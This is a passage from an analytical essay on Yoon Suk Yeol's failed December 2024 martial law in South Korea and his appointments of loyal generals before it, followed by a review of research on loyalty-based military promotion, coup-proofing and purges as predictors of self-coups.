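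## South Korea, 2023–2024: loyal appointments before martial law

Unlike two of Brazil's service chiefs, the generals whom President Yoon Suk Yeol had put in charge of South Korea's most sensitive commands cooperated. They sent troops to the National Assembly when he declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. The attempt still failed within about six hours. If Yoon prepared for it at all, he did so mainly by appointing men he trusted, with few open dismissals. Even so, opposition politicians warned of martial law more than three months beforehand.

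Yoon, a conservative, took office in May 2022. By 2024 the opposition Democratic Party had a majority in the Assembly, where it blocked his bills, cut his budget and impeached his officials. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), the court that later convicted him agreed that the constitution provides no adequate way to resolve such a deadlock.

### Three commands and a ministry

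The Defence Ministry reshuffled its senior officers in the autumn of 2023. By the end of the year, three generals held commands that would matter in a self-coup:

- Yeo In-hyung headed the Defence Counterintelligence Command, which watches for disloyalty inside the armed forces.
- Kwak Jong-keun headed the Army Special Warfare Command, which controls the special forces.
- Lee Jin-woo headed the Capital Defence Command, which guards Seoul.

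Every president has to fill these posts, so the appointments alone said little about Yoon's plans.

On 12 August 2024 Yoon nominated Kim Yong-hyun, a retired three-star general who ran his security service, as defence minister. The sitting minister, Shin Won-sik, became national security adviser, and the previous adviser moved to a new post. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, called the reshuffle unexpected and noted widespread speculation that growing security concerns had prompted it.

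Kim attended Chungam High School in Seoul, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kim Yong-hyun*, as did Yoon and Yeo. School ties matter a great deal in South Korean politics, and critics spoke of a "Chungam faction". The shared school is a reason Yoon might have trusted Kim and Yeo, but it doesn't show what he wanted from them.

| Date | Change | Lead time before 3 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Yeo, Kwak and Lee hold the three commands | About a year |
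| 12 August 2024 | Yoon nominates Kim and moves Shin out of the ministry | 16 weeks |
| Early September 2024 | Kim takes office | About 3 months |

Shin is the only person on this list whom Yoon may have removed because he might refuse orders. He kept a senior job close to the president but was no longer in the chain of command between Yoon and the generals.

### The opposition's warnings

Kim Min-seok, a senior Democratic Party lawmaker, said in August that the government might be preparing martial law to neutralize the opposition. Lee Jae-myung, the party's leader, took up the claim. Party members feared that Kim Yong-hyun's appointment would tighten the government's control over the military, and they pressed him on the claim at his confirmation hearing on 2 September. He rejected it (The Korea Times, 2024).

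The lawmakers offered little evidence beyond the change of ministers and unnamed "sources". Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party, accused them of spreading false rumours. "If there is even a shred of evidence, please share it with me," he said, according to The Korea Times. Some Democratic Party members then conceded that they had only "circumstances" that could suggest preparations. *Democratic Party fans claims Yoon is planning martial rule* (2024), a newspaper report carried on the web portal Daum, called the claims "unsupported".

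That was a fair description at the time. The accusers were Yoon's political enemies, and their legislative majority could vote to cancel martial law, so declaring it would have looked pointless unless soldiers also kept members out of the chamber. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* says that almost nobody, including its author, saw it coming, and that people mostly dismissed the August warning as "partisan banter".

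In October Kim Min-seok made a more specific accusation, that the government was trying to create a war situation and link it to martial law, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Min-seok*. He cited text messages in which a ruling-party lawmaker urged Shin to attack North Korean soldiers. The ruling party called the messages private. Kim could not prove the link to martial law, and the lawmaker may have meant only what he wrote. But courts have since found that Yoon had drones sent into North Korea to provoke a reaction that would give him a pretext for martial law.

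But Kim Min-seok was not always right. The Korea Times reported in *Lawmaker says he's '100 percent certain' of second martial law declaration* (2024) that on 5 December, two days after the decree, he said he was "100 percent certain" that Yoon would declare martial law again. Yoon never did. A politician who expects the worst of an opponent will sometimes predict a real self-coup, and outsiders need a way to tell that prediction from the wrong ones.

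### The night of 3 December

The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. The outcome therefore depended on whether enough members could reach the chamber and vote before the troops stopped them.

- **Before the announcement.** Yoon called 11 Cabinet members to his office. Several later testified that he told them of his decision without asking for their advice. He called nine others too late or not at all, according to Kim Tong-hyung (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*.
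- **About 10:30 p.m.** Yoon declared martial law on television. Police restricted access to the Assembly, then relaxed the restrictions for a while.
- **11 p.m.** A decree banning all political activity took effect. General Park An-su, the army chief of staff, had just become martial law commander and issued it in that capacity. He asked the national police chief, Jo Ji-ho, to close the Assembly, and the police began to turn everyone away, including members.
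- **Around 12:30 a.m.** More than 200 armed soldiers had entered the Assembly's buildings within about two hours of the declaration, The Korea Times' *Defense minister faces treason charges for proposing declaration of martial law* (2024) reported. Kwak ordered his men to remove the members.
- **About 1 a.m.** The members who had got past the soldiers and police voted unanimously to end martial law.
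- **About 4:30 a.m.** The Cabinet lifted it.

The most disputed minutes are those around Kwak's order. In his closing statement on appeal, Yoon argues that Kwak gave it at 12:24, seven minutes before the two men spoke by telephone, and that it must have come from the defence minister (Choi, 2026, *윤석열, 2심 최후진술서 "친위쿠데타 아냐"*). This argument concerns only Kwak, and in September 2026 a court found that Yoon had also told Lee Jin-woo to go into the chamber and carry the members out one by one.

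### Where the chain of command failed

Under South Korean law, command should have run from the president to Park as martial law commander. Instead, Kim Yong-hyun directed the troops himself, as his acting successor confirmed to the Assembly two days later (reported in Daum's *Yoon accepts Defense Minister Kim Yong-hyun's resignation, names successor*). Park said he had not ordered the deployment. Kim could bypass Park, the army's most senior officer, because the generals who controlled the troops took orders directly from Kim and passed them on.

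Those lower in the chain of command did not fully enforce the orders. The court that sentenced Lee and four other commanders noted that soldiers had used no direct physical force at the scene. It attributed this to field officers and troops carrying out their missions passively and to citizens resisting them, according to Choi (2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*. The police relaxed their first blockade of the building, and Mok Hyun-tae, the head of the Assembly's police guard, quietly let some members in, although he kept restricting access after he saw the troops arrive.

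The troops showed restraint partly because they were ordered to. Yoon ordered them not to carry live ammunition, Lee told his soldiers to go unarmed, and Park forbade the special forces to use Tasers or blank rounds, so entering the Assembly without ammunition does not by itself show that a soldier was reluctant. Reluctance probably also played a part, because the soldiers did not carry out their commanders' orders to remove members. Not all the field officers held back. In August 2026 a court sentenced Kim Hyun-tae, who led a special forces group into the Assembly, to 12 years in prison (Financial News, 2026).

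Secrecy probably weakened the operation as well. Asia Business Daily's *"Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason"*, which prints a summary of the judgment against Yoon, describes how Kim Yong-hyun hid the full plan even from officers such as Yeo. He worried about security and thought they might resist, so he only hinted at their missions. The commanders guessed what he meant and partly hoped it would never happen. Shortly before the declaration, Kim told people around him that information seemed to be leaking, according to The Korea Times' *Former defense minister warned of leaks before martial law declaration, reports say* (2024), and the plotters may have hurried as a result.

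So Yoon's side did not fully trust even the generals it had appointed. Keeping the plan from them gave them no time to organize a refusal, but it also left them little time to prepare their men. The police chief learned of the troop deployment only that day.

### The special counsel's case for a long plan

In December 2025, after a 180-day investigation, special counsel Cho Eun-suk concluded that Yoon and his associates had been planning martial law since before October 2023 (Newsday, 2025). Cho said they had reshuffled top officers to put associates in key posts, removed a defence minister who opposed the plan, and held dinners to win support among military leaders. If this is right, the appointments were an enabling purge, carried out mostly by installing associates rather than removing opponents.

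The strongest evidence for the early date is a notebook kept by Noh Sang-won, a former head of military intelligence. According to Financial News' *Special Prosecutor on Insurrection* (2026), it contains steps for imposing martial law, plans to detain politicians, and entries on generals' appointments. Cho's team compared those entries with the actual appointments and concluded that Noh had written them in advance. But the notebook has no clear date, so he could have written them after the appointments.

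The special counsel traces the planning discussions for martial law to a private dinner Yoon had on 29 March 2024 with Shin, Kim Yong-hyun, Yeo and the head of the intelligence service. Asia Business Daily reported that at another private dinner, on 1 October, Yoon said, "Bring Han Donghoon here. I will shoot him dead."

A second special counsel, Kwon Chang-young, reopened the question in 2026. His team said that on 29 November 2023 Yoon asked Admiral Kim Myung-soo, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether he would carry out any order. The admiral said he would follow orders that were just, and Yoon allegedly became furious. A year later, Yoon chose the army chief instead of the chairman as his martial law commander. If the account is accurate, Yoon was looking for people who might refuse orders a year before the decree. But the admiral told investigators about the exchange only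 after Yoon's fall.

Shin, the minister Yoon had moved aside, disputed much of the special counsel's case when he testified in Yoon's appeal in September 2026. Financial News' *Shin Won-sik Says Yoon's Remarks on the Military's Role* (2026) reports that he denied hearing Yoon speak of "emergency powers" at the March dinner. He said that an "extraordinary measure" had come up in passing, and that he had read too much into it because he had lived through the 1979 military coup. Shin had been close to Yoon and may have wanted to protect Yoon or himself.

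Shin's stronger objection is that General Kang Ho-pil received the Ground Operations Command, the key post for mobilizing large forces. Kang had reportedly opposed martial law, and had talked of retiring after hearing Yoon's agitated remarks in Hawaii in July 2024. A president who was carefully filling posts for a self-coup would probably not have chosen him. But Yoon may not have needed Kang's troops, since the plan relied on smaller units already in or near the capital.

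### What the courts accepted

On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. It held that he had sent troops to stop the Assembly from functioning for a considerable time, but it rejected the claim that he had planned this long in advance. It found that Yoon had decided to seize the Assembly by force only on 1 December 2024, two days before the decree. The judges could not tell when Noh had written the notebook, and they thought Yoon's remarks over meals might have been just complaints. They also found the measures too crude to have been long prepared.

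Kim Yong-hyun's secrecy could have made a long-considered plan look improvised, which weakens that last argument. Louis-Napoléon's officers also drew up a plan in September 1851 and dropped it before trying again.

Later rulings suggest that the decision took longer than two days. In September 2026 the judges in the commanders' trial found that Yeo had prepared over a long period. He had met Yoon and Kim several times before the decree, and his notes, which listed 14 people to arrest, largely matched what happened. On 4 December an appeals court found that Yoon had approved the drone flights to create conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The flights began in October 2024, so he must have been considering martial law by then, even if he settled the details much later.

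None of these findings shows that Yoon chose Yeo, Kwak and Lee in 2023 with a self-coup in mind. He may have promoted officers he liked and only later found them useful, much as Louis-Napoléon probably saw the advantage of Changarnier's dismissal only months after it. Kim Yong-hyun's appointment looks more suspicious because it came closer to the decree, which he helped to plan. But the courts have not established that Yoon appointed him for that purpose.

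The main insurrection cases stand as follows in early December 2026:

| Defendant | Post in December 2024 | Sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Life | Appeal ruling due 26 January 2027 |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defence minister | 30 years | On appeal |
| Han Duck-soo | Prime minister | 23 years, cut to 15 | Supreme Court ordered a new appeal hearing in November |
| Jo Ji-ho | National police chief | 12 years | On appeal |
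| Yeo In-hyung | Counterintelligence commander | 18 years | First ruling, September 2026 |
| Lee Jin-woo | Capital defence commander | 15 years | First ruling, September 2026 |
| Park An-su | Army chief of staff | 10 years | First ruling, September 2026 |
| Kwak Jong-keun | Special warfare commander | 9 years | First ruling, September 2026 |

Kwak received the shortest term of the five commanders, although the court thought he had played the leading role in sending special forces to the Assembly. He had confessed early and testified consistently against Yoon. The court found too little evidence that Park had joined in any planning before the night of martial law.

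*그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court has ruled for the first time that the martial law was an insurrection. The remaining trials depend largely on whether each defendant knew the purpose of the martial law. *사형 구형받은 尹 "내란 아냐" 항변* (Hong and Lee, 2026) reports that two officers whose units went to the Assembly and the election commission have been acquitted, and that Yoon's lawyers cite those verdicts in his defence.

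In July 2026 the Supreme Court also upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence for bypassing his Cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest. In the drone case, the appeals court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23. He maintains that he declared martial law only to alert the public to the opposition's obstruction, and that he always expected the Assembly to lift it. The Constitutional Court rejected the first claim when it removed him from office in April 2025. The second is hard to reconcile with the list of people his defence minister wanted arrested. The first three people on it were the Assembly's speaker; Lee Jae-myung, who had repeated the warning; and Han Dong-hoon, who had asked to see the evidence for it.

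## What research finds about promoting officers for loyalty

Yoon's generals were loyal enough to send troops to the National Assembly, but they did not get the members out of the chamber in time. Loyalty-based promotion means filling posts by personal or political attachment to the leader instead of by competence or seniority. Many scholars think a ruler who promotes this way gives up ability to get loyalty, because the most capable subordinates are also the most dangerous to him. They call this the loyalty–competence trade-off. If they are right, a run of mediocre appointments could be a warning sign, but if rulers can get both, a general chosen for loyalty may look just like one chosen for merit.

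### Why a capable subordinate can be dangerous

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin set out the trade-off between loyalty and competence in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach remembers as the first formal model of it. The ruler first chooses how able a vizier, or adviser, to hire. An enemy then appears who may be strong or weak, and an able vizier is more likely to know which and use that knowledge to decide whether to betray the ruler. A less able vizier is therefore safer and needs less pay to stay loyal. But the ruler will not hire a complete fool, because a fool would waste money guarding against harmless enemies.

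A simplified example (not Egorov and Sonin's own) shows how this works. Plotters ask an adviser to join them. If he stays loyal, he keeps a position worth 40 points to him. If he joins and the plot succeeds, he gets 100 points. If it fails, the ruler has him killed and he gets nothing. He should join only if he thinks the plot has a better than 40% chance of succeeding.

The ruler is vulnerable enough that 30 of every 100 such plots would succeed with the adviser's help. An adviser who can't tell which plots would succeed puts the chance at 30% and always stays loyal. One who judges correctly 80% of the time will recognize 24 of the 30 plots that would succeed, but will also wrongly expect 14 of the 70 others to succeed. Of the 38 plots that look promising to him, 24 would succeed, or 63%, so he joins a plot when it looks promising.

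| Adviser judges plots correctly | Vulnerable ruler (30 in 100 plots can succeed) | Secure ruler (10 in 100 can succeed) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 39% chance when a plot looks good: stays loyal | 14%: stays loyal |
| 80% of the time | 63%: betrays | 31%: stays loyal |

In general, if *s* is the share of plots that can succeed and *a* is the adviser's accuracy, a plot that looks good to him succeeds with probability *sa*/(*sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)). The better adviser is as honest as the worse one, but he betrays the vulnerable ruler because he can better tell when a plot will succeed. He would serve a secure ruler faithfully. The vulnerable ruler could keep him by making his position worth more than 63 points, but would give up less by hiring someone worse. This is why Egorov and Sonin expect weak rulers in particular to surround themselves with mediocre people.

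In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two called their work a "toy model", meaning it gives a rough idea of how things work but is of little use for precise forecasts.

### When a strong enemy keeps generals loyal

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, think the trade-off between loyalty and competence is a false choice for rulers. They object that in Egorov and Sonin's model, a vizier's competence does not affect his ability to defeat the enemy. In their own model, an able general is more likely to defeat both the enemy and the ruler. The ruler picks a general and decides how many troops and weapons to give him. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup, and whoever is left in charge faces the enemy.

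A general who seizes power must therefore also deal with the enemy. Suppose ruling is worth 100 points to him and his present position 40. A coup would succeed 90% of the time, but he would lose 20 points whether or not it succeeded.

- **Weak enemy.** He would defeat this enemy 75% of the time. Loyalty is worth 30 points to him (75% of 40), and a coup is worth 47.5 (90% of 75 points, minus the cost of 20). He rebels.
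- **Strong enemy.** He would win only 25% of the time. Loyalty is worth 10 points and a coup 2.5, so he stays loyal.

In the model, a ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always keep his general loyal, if necessary by giving him a smaller army. He picks the ablest general he can find among the groups that benefit most from his rule, because he pays nothing extra for ability and troops are expensive. He risks a coup when the general knows more about the enemy than he does. He may then overestimate the enemy and give an army big enough for a coup to a general who knows the threat is small.

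Experimental evidence gives the older view some support. Bausch (2018), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies*, had participants lead groups in simulated wars and choose who would command. Leaders whose commanders could stage coups were more likely to choose loyalty over ability, or to rotate their commanders, than leaders who were safe or had to win elections. The participants did not disagree about the enemy, so the uncertainty McMahon and Slantchev describe cannot explain their choices. But a real ruler can also hire an able general and keep that general's army small, so he may be less inclined to sacrifice ability for loyalty.

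### Officers who stand aside

In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine, 2022), officers can betray a ruler either by staging a coup or by failing to defend him against a popular uprising or a rebellion. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little reason to risk much for him. According to Paine, they will reliably fight for him only against a radical movement that threatens everyone at the top of the regime, including themselves. A strong enemy therefore does not always make officers loyal, because they may expect to get on well with the winner.

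Zakharov (2016) makes a similar argument about individuals in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*. A skilled official can expect the next ruler to need him too, so he has less reason to work to save a ruler in danger than an official with no prospects elsewhere.

Officers can also combine the two kinds of disloyalty. In April 2019, during mass protests in Sudan, the army removed the dictator Omar al-Bashir and took power itself. Kingma Neu (2021) notes that soldiers can desert a ruler in milder ways, such as by carrying out his orders inefficiently. The court found that South Korean troops had done something close to this inside the Assembly.

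### Ten thousand Chinese appointments

*How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly 2022) is the largest study of promotions, covering more than 10,000 appointments of 1,231 senior officers in China's People's Liberation Army. Its main analysis uses 674 officers from 1978 to 2019 who had reached at least the level of deputy commander or deputy political commissar of a military region. Mattingly counted an officer as tied to a top leader if the two had served in the same region or district at the same time. For example, while Xi Jinping was governor of Fujian province, he promised that its defence forces would escape a planned 50% cut in the government's workforce. He later promoted Wang Jiaocheng, an officer he had probably met there, to command a military region.

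About a fifth of officers without a tie to a top leader reached the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee. The share was 19 percentage points higher, or almost double, among officers with a tie. A college or military academy education was associated with an increase of 13 points, and combat experience with an increase of 31. Chinese leaders therefore generally promoted officers who showed signs of either loyalty or competence, rather than simply choosing loyal officers over competent ones. In this comparison, combat experience counted for more than a tie to a leader.

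The mix of generals changed when leaders felt threatened. Mattingly identified two periods of domestic threat. Around the 1987 party congress, there were mass protests and a split in the leadership, and around the 2012 congress, Bo Xilai, a member of the Politburo, tried to gain power. In these periods, 39% of the generals on the Central Committee had ties to a top leader, compared with 21% at other times. In the late 1990s, when a crisis over Taiwan raised the danger of war with the United States, 23% had combat experience, compared with 6% at other times.

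This supports the idea that rulers want loyalty most when they fear people at home. But the evidence covers only two periods of domestic threat, one main period of foreign threat, and a small number of men. In recent years about forty of the committee's roughly 200 members have been current or former officers, so a rise from 21% to 39% would mean about seven more men with ties. Working in the same region also doesn't prove that two people trusted each other, and an officer with such a tie may be as able as one without it. Mattingly expects the pattern mainly in countries where the ruling party and the army are closely connected and no armed rebels threaten the government.

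### Good commands and dirty work in Argentina

Argentina's last military dictatorship, which took power in 1976, used good postings to secure the loyalty of able officers rather than simply trusting them. *The Authoritarian Security Apparatus* (Gläßel, González and Scharpf, 2024) examines where the regime sent its officers. The most attractive field commands were close to an officer's home region. According to a summary by the Hertie School in Berlin, these tended to go to highly skilled men who had waited a long time for a command and so had the most reason to be resentful. From outside, these appointments would look like ordinary rewards for merit.

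It staffed its secret police differently. Scharpf and Gläßel, in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, traced all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the unit at the centre of the regime's kidnappings and killings. An infantry officer who finished at the bottom of his class had a 9% chance of serving there, against 2.5% for one who finished at the top. Argentina's army forced out officers whom it repeatedly passed over for promotion, so a weak record at the academy could end a career early. Service in the battalion gave such men a way to prove their worth, so they needed the regime more than their classmates did, even if they were no fonder of it.

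In their 2026 book, *Making a Career in Dictatorship*, the two researchers add that officers with stalled careers may also join coups. They call this "forcing" a way up under a new leader, and they call moving into repressive work "detouring", according to the University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026). Their book draws on the careers of 15,000 Argentine officers. A reviewer at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) admired the data but was less convinced that the findings apply to other countries.

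Montesinos, the discharged captain, fits their argument well because he could regain influence over Peru's army only through a president who needed him. An observer might therefore learn more by asking what position a newly promoted officer would have without the leader than by asking whether the two are friends.

### Saddam Hussein's generals

Promoting officers for loyalty can be disastrous in war. Caitlin Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that the measures rulers take against coups make their armies fight worse. For example, before Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, Saddam Hussein had given the most sensitive posts to members of his Ba'ath Party, fellow Sunni Arabs and men from around his home town of Tikrit. Many proved incompetent, and their slow advance gave Iran's army, still in disorder after the 1979 revolution, time to recover and push the Iraqis back. Saddam then replaced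 many commanders, and the army improved.

He may not have known that he was giving up ability for loyalty. McMahon and Slantchev cite research finding that he believed any Ba'ath leader could also be a competent commander, and a regime slogan equated the good soldier with the good Ba'athist. In their view, he had wanted able men all along and corrected his mistake when the war exposed it.

McMahon and Slantchev tested this by looking at what happened after the war. If Saddam had tolerated able generals only because he needed them against Iran, he should have removed them once the danger had passed. Of the 27 men other than Saddam in the high command of 1987 and 1988, 19 kept their posts or rose higher over the next two years or so. Two retired, two died, and the other four could not be traced. This is evidence against a quick return to cronies, but the test covered only a short period. Saddam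 invaded Kuwait in August 1990, two years after the fighting with Iran ended, and needed capable generals again.

Measures against coups can also make rebellion at home more likely. Powell (2017) studied authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011 and found that those with heavy coup-proofing were considerably more likely to suffer civil war, but only when the risk of a coup was high. Powell argues that this is because a ruler who fears a coup hesitates to send his most reliable units away to fight rebels.

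### How stacking affects those who remain

Stacking means filling an organization with the leader's supporters or members of his own group. It also affects the officers who keep their posts, because they see who gets promoted. If agreeable officers are promoted, an officer who thinks the leader is making a mistake has a reason to keep quiet. He can still object and risk his career, or he can resign. General Beck did both in 1938, and his resignation removed one of the few people who had been giving Hitler bad news.

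The loss can be much greater than you would expect from the number of removals. If a ruler has five advisers, each with a 40% chance of noticing and reporting a serious flaw in a plan, he will hear of the flaw 92% of the time. If he replaces two of them with men who never bring bad news, this falls to 78%. But if the other three conclude that bad news is unwelcome and become half as likely to report a problem, it falls to 49%, and most of the loss comes from the advisers he kept.

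The ruler may not notice any of this, because a staff that has stopped reporting problems looks much like one that has none to report. A gatekeeper makes the problems even harder to notice. Senior Peruvian officers could reach Fujimori only through Montesinos, so an officer who distrusted Montesinos had no way to tell Fujimori. In South Korea, Kim Yong-hyun only hinted to his commanders about the plan for martial law. If they had felt free to discuss it, Yoon might have learned beforehand how hard it would be to get soldiers to drag elected members out of the chamber.

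This kind of silence could make a self-coup both more likely to be attempted and more likely to fail, because fewer people try to talk the leader out of it and he hears less about what could go wrong. Researchers will find this hard to measure because there is no record of the warnings people withheld.

### When loyal appointments provoke a coup

Officers who expect the ruler to replace them may attempt a coup before the replacements are complete. Harkness (2016), in *The ethnic army and the state*, studied this in Africa, where many leaders filled their armies with members of their own ethnic group. Earlier cross-country comparisons had found little consistent evidence linking ethnicity to coups.

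Harkness found in *When Soldiers Rebel* that the risk of a coup comes from changing the ethnic makeup of the officer corps. After independence, countries whose leaders built ethnic armies out of a diverse officer corps had nearly four times as many coup attempts as others. Reversing the change later was also risky. When an election brought in a leader who did not share the identity of the ethnic army he inherited, the likelihood of a coup rose from under 25% to 66%.

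Kenya's only coup attempt came in 1982, while President Daniel arap Moi was dismantling the ethnically stacked army he had inherited from his predecessor. Moi had purged the high command first, but junior officers from the Luo and Kikuyu ethnic groups still rebelled. They seized Nairobi airport and the national radio station before loyal army units defeated them.

A ruler who survives the change may be safe for a long time. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for three decades. By the end, almost 80% of the officer corps came from his home region, according to the military magazine ADF.

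Leaders who already fear a coup may be the ones who stack their armies, so some of those coups might have happened anyway. Ethnic stacking is also easier to recognize than personal favouritism. An officer from an excluded ethnic group knows at once that he has no future in the army, whereas one outside a president's circle of friends can still try to join it. Even so, the risk of provoking a coup gives rulers a good reason to make such changes slowly or disguise them as routine. Louis-Napoléon moved his regiments quietly, and Fujimori made many of his changes around the turn of the year, when commanders retired anyway.

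### What applies to self-coups

Most of this research is about rulers protecting themselves. In the models, subordinates might overthrow or desert the ruler. But a president attempting a self-coup needs subordinates to do something illegal for him, so they can often stop him by doing nothing.

Egorov and Sonin's point about information still applies when an officer is deciding whether to obey an order to close the parliament. The officer has to guess whether the attempt will fail, and an able officer guesses better. A president whose attempt is likely to fail therefore has a reason to prefer commanders who can't judge its chances. A president with strong public support, like Fujimori in 1992, may have less need to worry about able commanders.

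However, hiring mediocre officers will not be enough if the president cannot punish them severely. In the first example, an adviser who joined a failed plot lost everything. Suppose he instead retired on a pension worth 20 points. A 30% chance of 100 points and a 70% chance of 20 are worth 44 on average, more than the 40 he gets for staying loyal, so even an adviser who could not judge a plot's chances at all would join. Refusing an order is not the same as joining a plot, but the comparison suggests why elected presidents often need some other way to control their officers. Bolsonaro had no such control over Freire Gomes, who could expect the army to outlast Bolsonaro's presidency. Paine makes a similar argument about competent armies.

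Choosing loyal but less able officers probably does less harm to a self-coup than to a war effort. Saddam's commanders had to fight a foreign army for eight years, while a president who closes a parliament may need only a few hundred soldiers for one night, facing people who are mostly unarmed. A ruler at war may keep good generals because he needs them. A president planning a self-coup has less reason to do so, though Yoon's failure suggests that even a one-night operation takes some skill.

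McMahon and Slantchev's argument about strong enemies applies less well to self-coups. A dangerous enemy may discourage a general from seizing power himself, but that doesn't mean he will help the president close the parliament. He might refuse that too, because a constitutional crisis would be too dangerous for a country under threat. An enemy can be more useful to the president as a pretext, as when Yoon had drones sent into North Korea.

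Promotions also reveal little about whether a leader wants to keep his power or extend it. Mattingly treats the promotion of officers with ties to top leaders around 2012 as a response to a threat. In 2018 China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, which allowed Xi to stay on. This was not a self-coup in Goldsmith's sense, because the procedure was legal. The list of promotions would look the same whether Xi promoted his associates only to protect himself and later found their support useful, or also meant to extend his power from the start.

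## How far a purge predicts a seizure of power

Several researchers have counted purges, which are easier to count than promotions. To use a purge as a warning of a self-coup, an observer needs to know how often each happens. Military purges are common and self-coups are rare, so most purges do not lead to a self-coup.

### How often dictators purge their armies

*Purging Militaries* introduces a dataset of 1,007 purges under 566 leaders in 116 dictatorships from 1965 to 2005. Researchers searched news reports for words such as "dismiss", "reshuffle" and "sack", and recorded who lost which post and the apparent reason. The purges range from the removal of a single defence minister to the removal of more than a hundred people. In most regions, a dictatorship had about a 25% chance of at least one purge in a given year, compared with 18% in Latin America.

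Dictators often say that the officers they remove were incompetent or corrupt. The dataset therefore includes removals of every kind and lists the apparent reasons separately, such as an officer's popularity with his colleagues, his criticism of the leader's policies or his part in a plot. The article's list of reasons does not include preparing to seize more power, so readers cannot look up how many of these purges were enabling ones.

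### Why rulers purge when they feel safe

A ruler who purges his officers may provoke the coup he wants to prevent. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was abroad. The army arrested Sharif within 17 hours.

*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) uses a formal model to explain when a ruler can risk a purge. Dismissed officers keep their friends in the forces for a while, so a purge weakens them only later. The chance that a coup would succeed is *p*₁ now and would be *p*₂ later without a purge. A purge of strength *c* cuts the later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The officers will tolerate the purge as long as this reduced chance is at least *p*₁, because they lose nothing by waiting. The ruler can therefore purge safely up to *c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1, and he does so if the benefit is worth the trouble.

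For example, if a coup would succeed 20% of the time today and 40% of the time next year, a ruler can purge officers until next year's chance is also 20%. If a coup is more likely to succeed today than next year, the officers already have a reason to strike now, and a purge gives them another reason.

Sudduth examined when dictators purge, using data on 438 leaders in 111 dictatorships from 1969 to 2003. Leaders who had taken power in a coup purged most in their first years, when few officers were ready to attempt another. Other leaders purged least just after taking office. In the thesis that led to this work, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Koga (2013) argues that a failed coup gives a ruler a similar opportunity to purge.

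Fujimori replaced two service chiefs on the day he took office, which differs from what Sudduth found among dictators who had come to power without a coup. But Fujimori was an elected president using an ordinary legal power, and Sudduth's data exclude such leaders.

The base rate also depends on the definition of a purge. Sudduth found purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or 10%, compared with 25% in the later dataset. One reason for the lower rate is that Sudduth did not count officers removed purely for incompetence or other non-political reasons.

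### Whom new dictators remove

Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, followed 289 members of 32 ruling bodies, such as juntas and politburos, whose leaders had taken power in a coup that replaced the whole regime. They counted a member as purged if the leader expelled him from the ruling body and he also lost all his other political posts. Leaders purged 31 members, or about 11%.

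Among members with a recent career in the army or security services, the leader purged 17% of those who had played a key part in the coup, but only 3.5% of the rest. The key plotters had already helped overthrow one ruler and might overthrow another. The leader also purged 14% of civilians who had not been key plotters. Goldring and Matthews explain that a ruler who came to power with the army's help loses less by purging a civilian than an officer, because he relies on officers to protect him from protesters and foreign enemies.

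The figure for civilians is a reason to doubt that their removal signals a coming self-coup. A civilian without troops is less dangerous to the ruler but easier to remove, so new dictators may remove civilians quite often for ordinary reasons. The finding concerns members of ruling bodies, though, and may not hold for legal advisers or election officials.

### Dismissals and reshuffles

A ruler can also move an official of doubtful loyalty to another post instead of dismissing them. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) compares the two methods using the cabinets of 402 autocratic leaders between 1967 and 2020. In an average year, these leaders dismissed about 22% of their ministers and reshuffled about 18%.

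Dismissing officials and reshuffling them had opposite effects on leaders' survival in office. The estimated chance that a leader loses office within the year rises from 6.5% to 23.5% as the dismissal rate goes from its lowest to its highest level, but falls from 12% to 4% as the reshuffle rate rises. Baturo and Olar argue that officials who see their colleagues dismissed expect to be next and have less reason to stay loyal, whereas officials who move from post to post keep a stake in the regime but never build a following. For example, Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight heads of his security police, the KGB, between 1994 and 2020. Seven moved to other posts and one retired.

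A careful ruler who wanted to remove someone who might refuse orders would therefore have good reason to reassign him, and a count of dismissals would miss the change. Yoon reassigned Shin Won-sik, though possibly for a different reason.

It can also be hard to tell, on the day a minister leaves, whether he has been reshuffled or dismissed. Baturo and Olar use hindsight to separate the two. They count a minister who leaves the cabinet as reshuffled if he later comes back, and as dismissed if he never returns.

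### What the base rate implies

*Purging Militaries* records about 25 purges a year, and Goldsmith's count of self-coups averages about two a year. If exactly one purge preceded each self-coup, about 2 in 25 purges, or 8%, would precede a self-coup.

This estimate is only illustrative. The purge data cover only dictatorships, from 1965 to 2005, while Goldsmith's self-coup data cover 1950 to 2022 and include elected leaders. Several purges may also precede one self-coup, as they did in Peru. If three purges preceded every self-coup, the share of purges followed by a self-coup would be 24%. If half of all self-coups had no purge before them and the rest had one each, it would be 4%.

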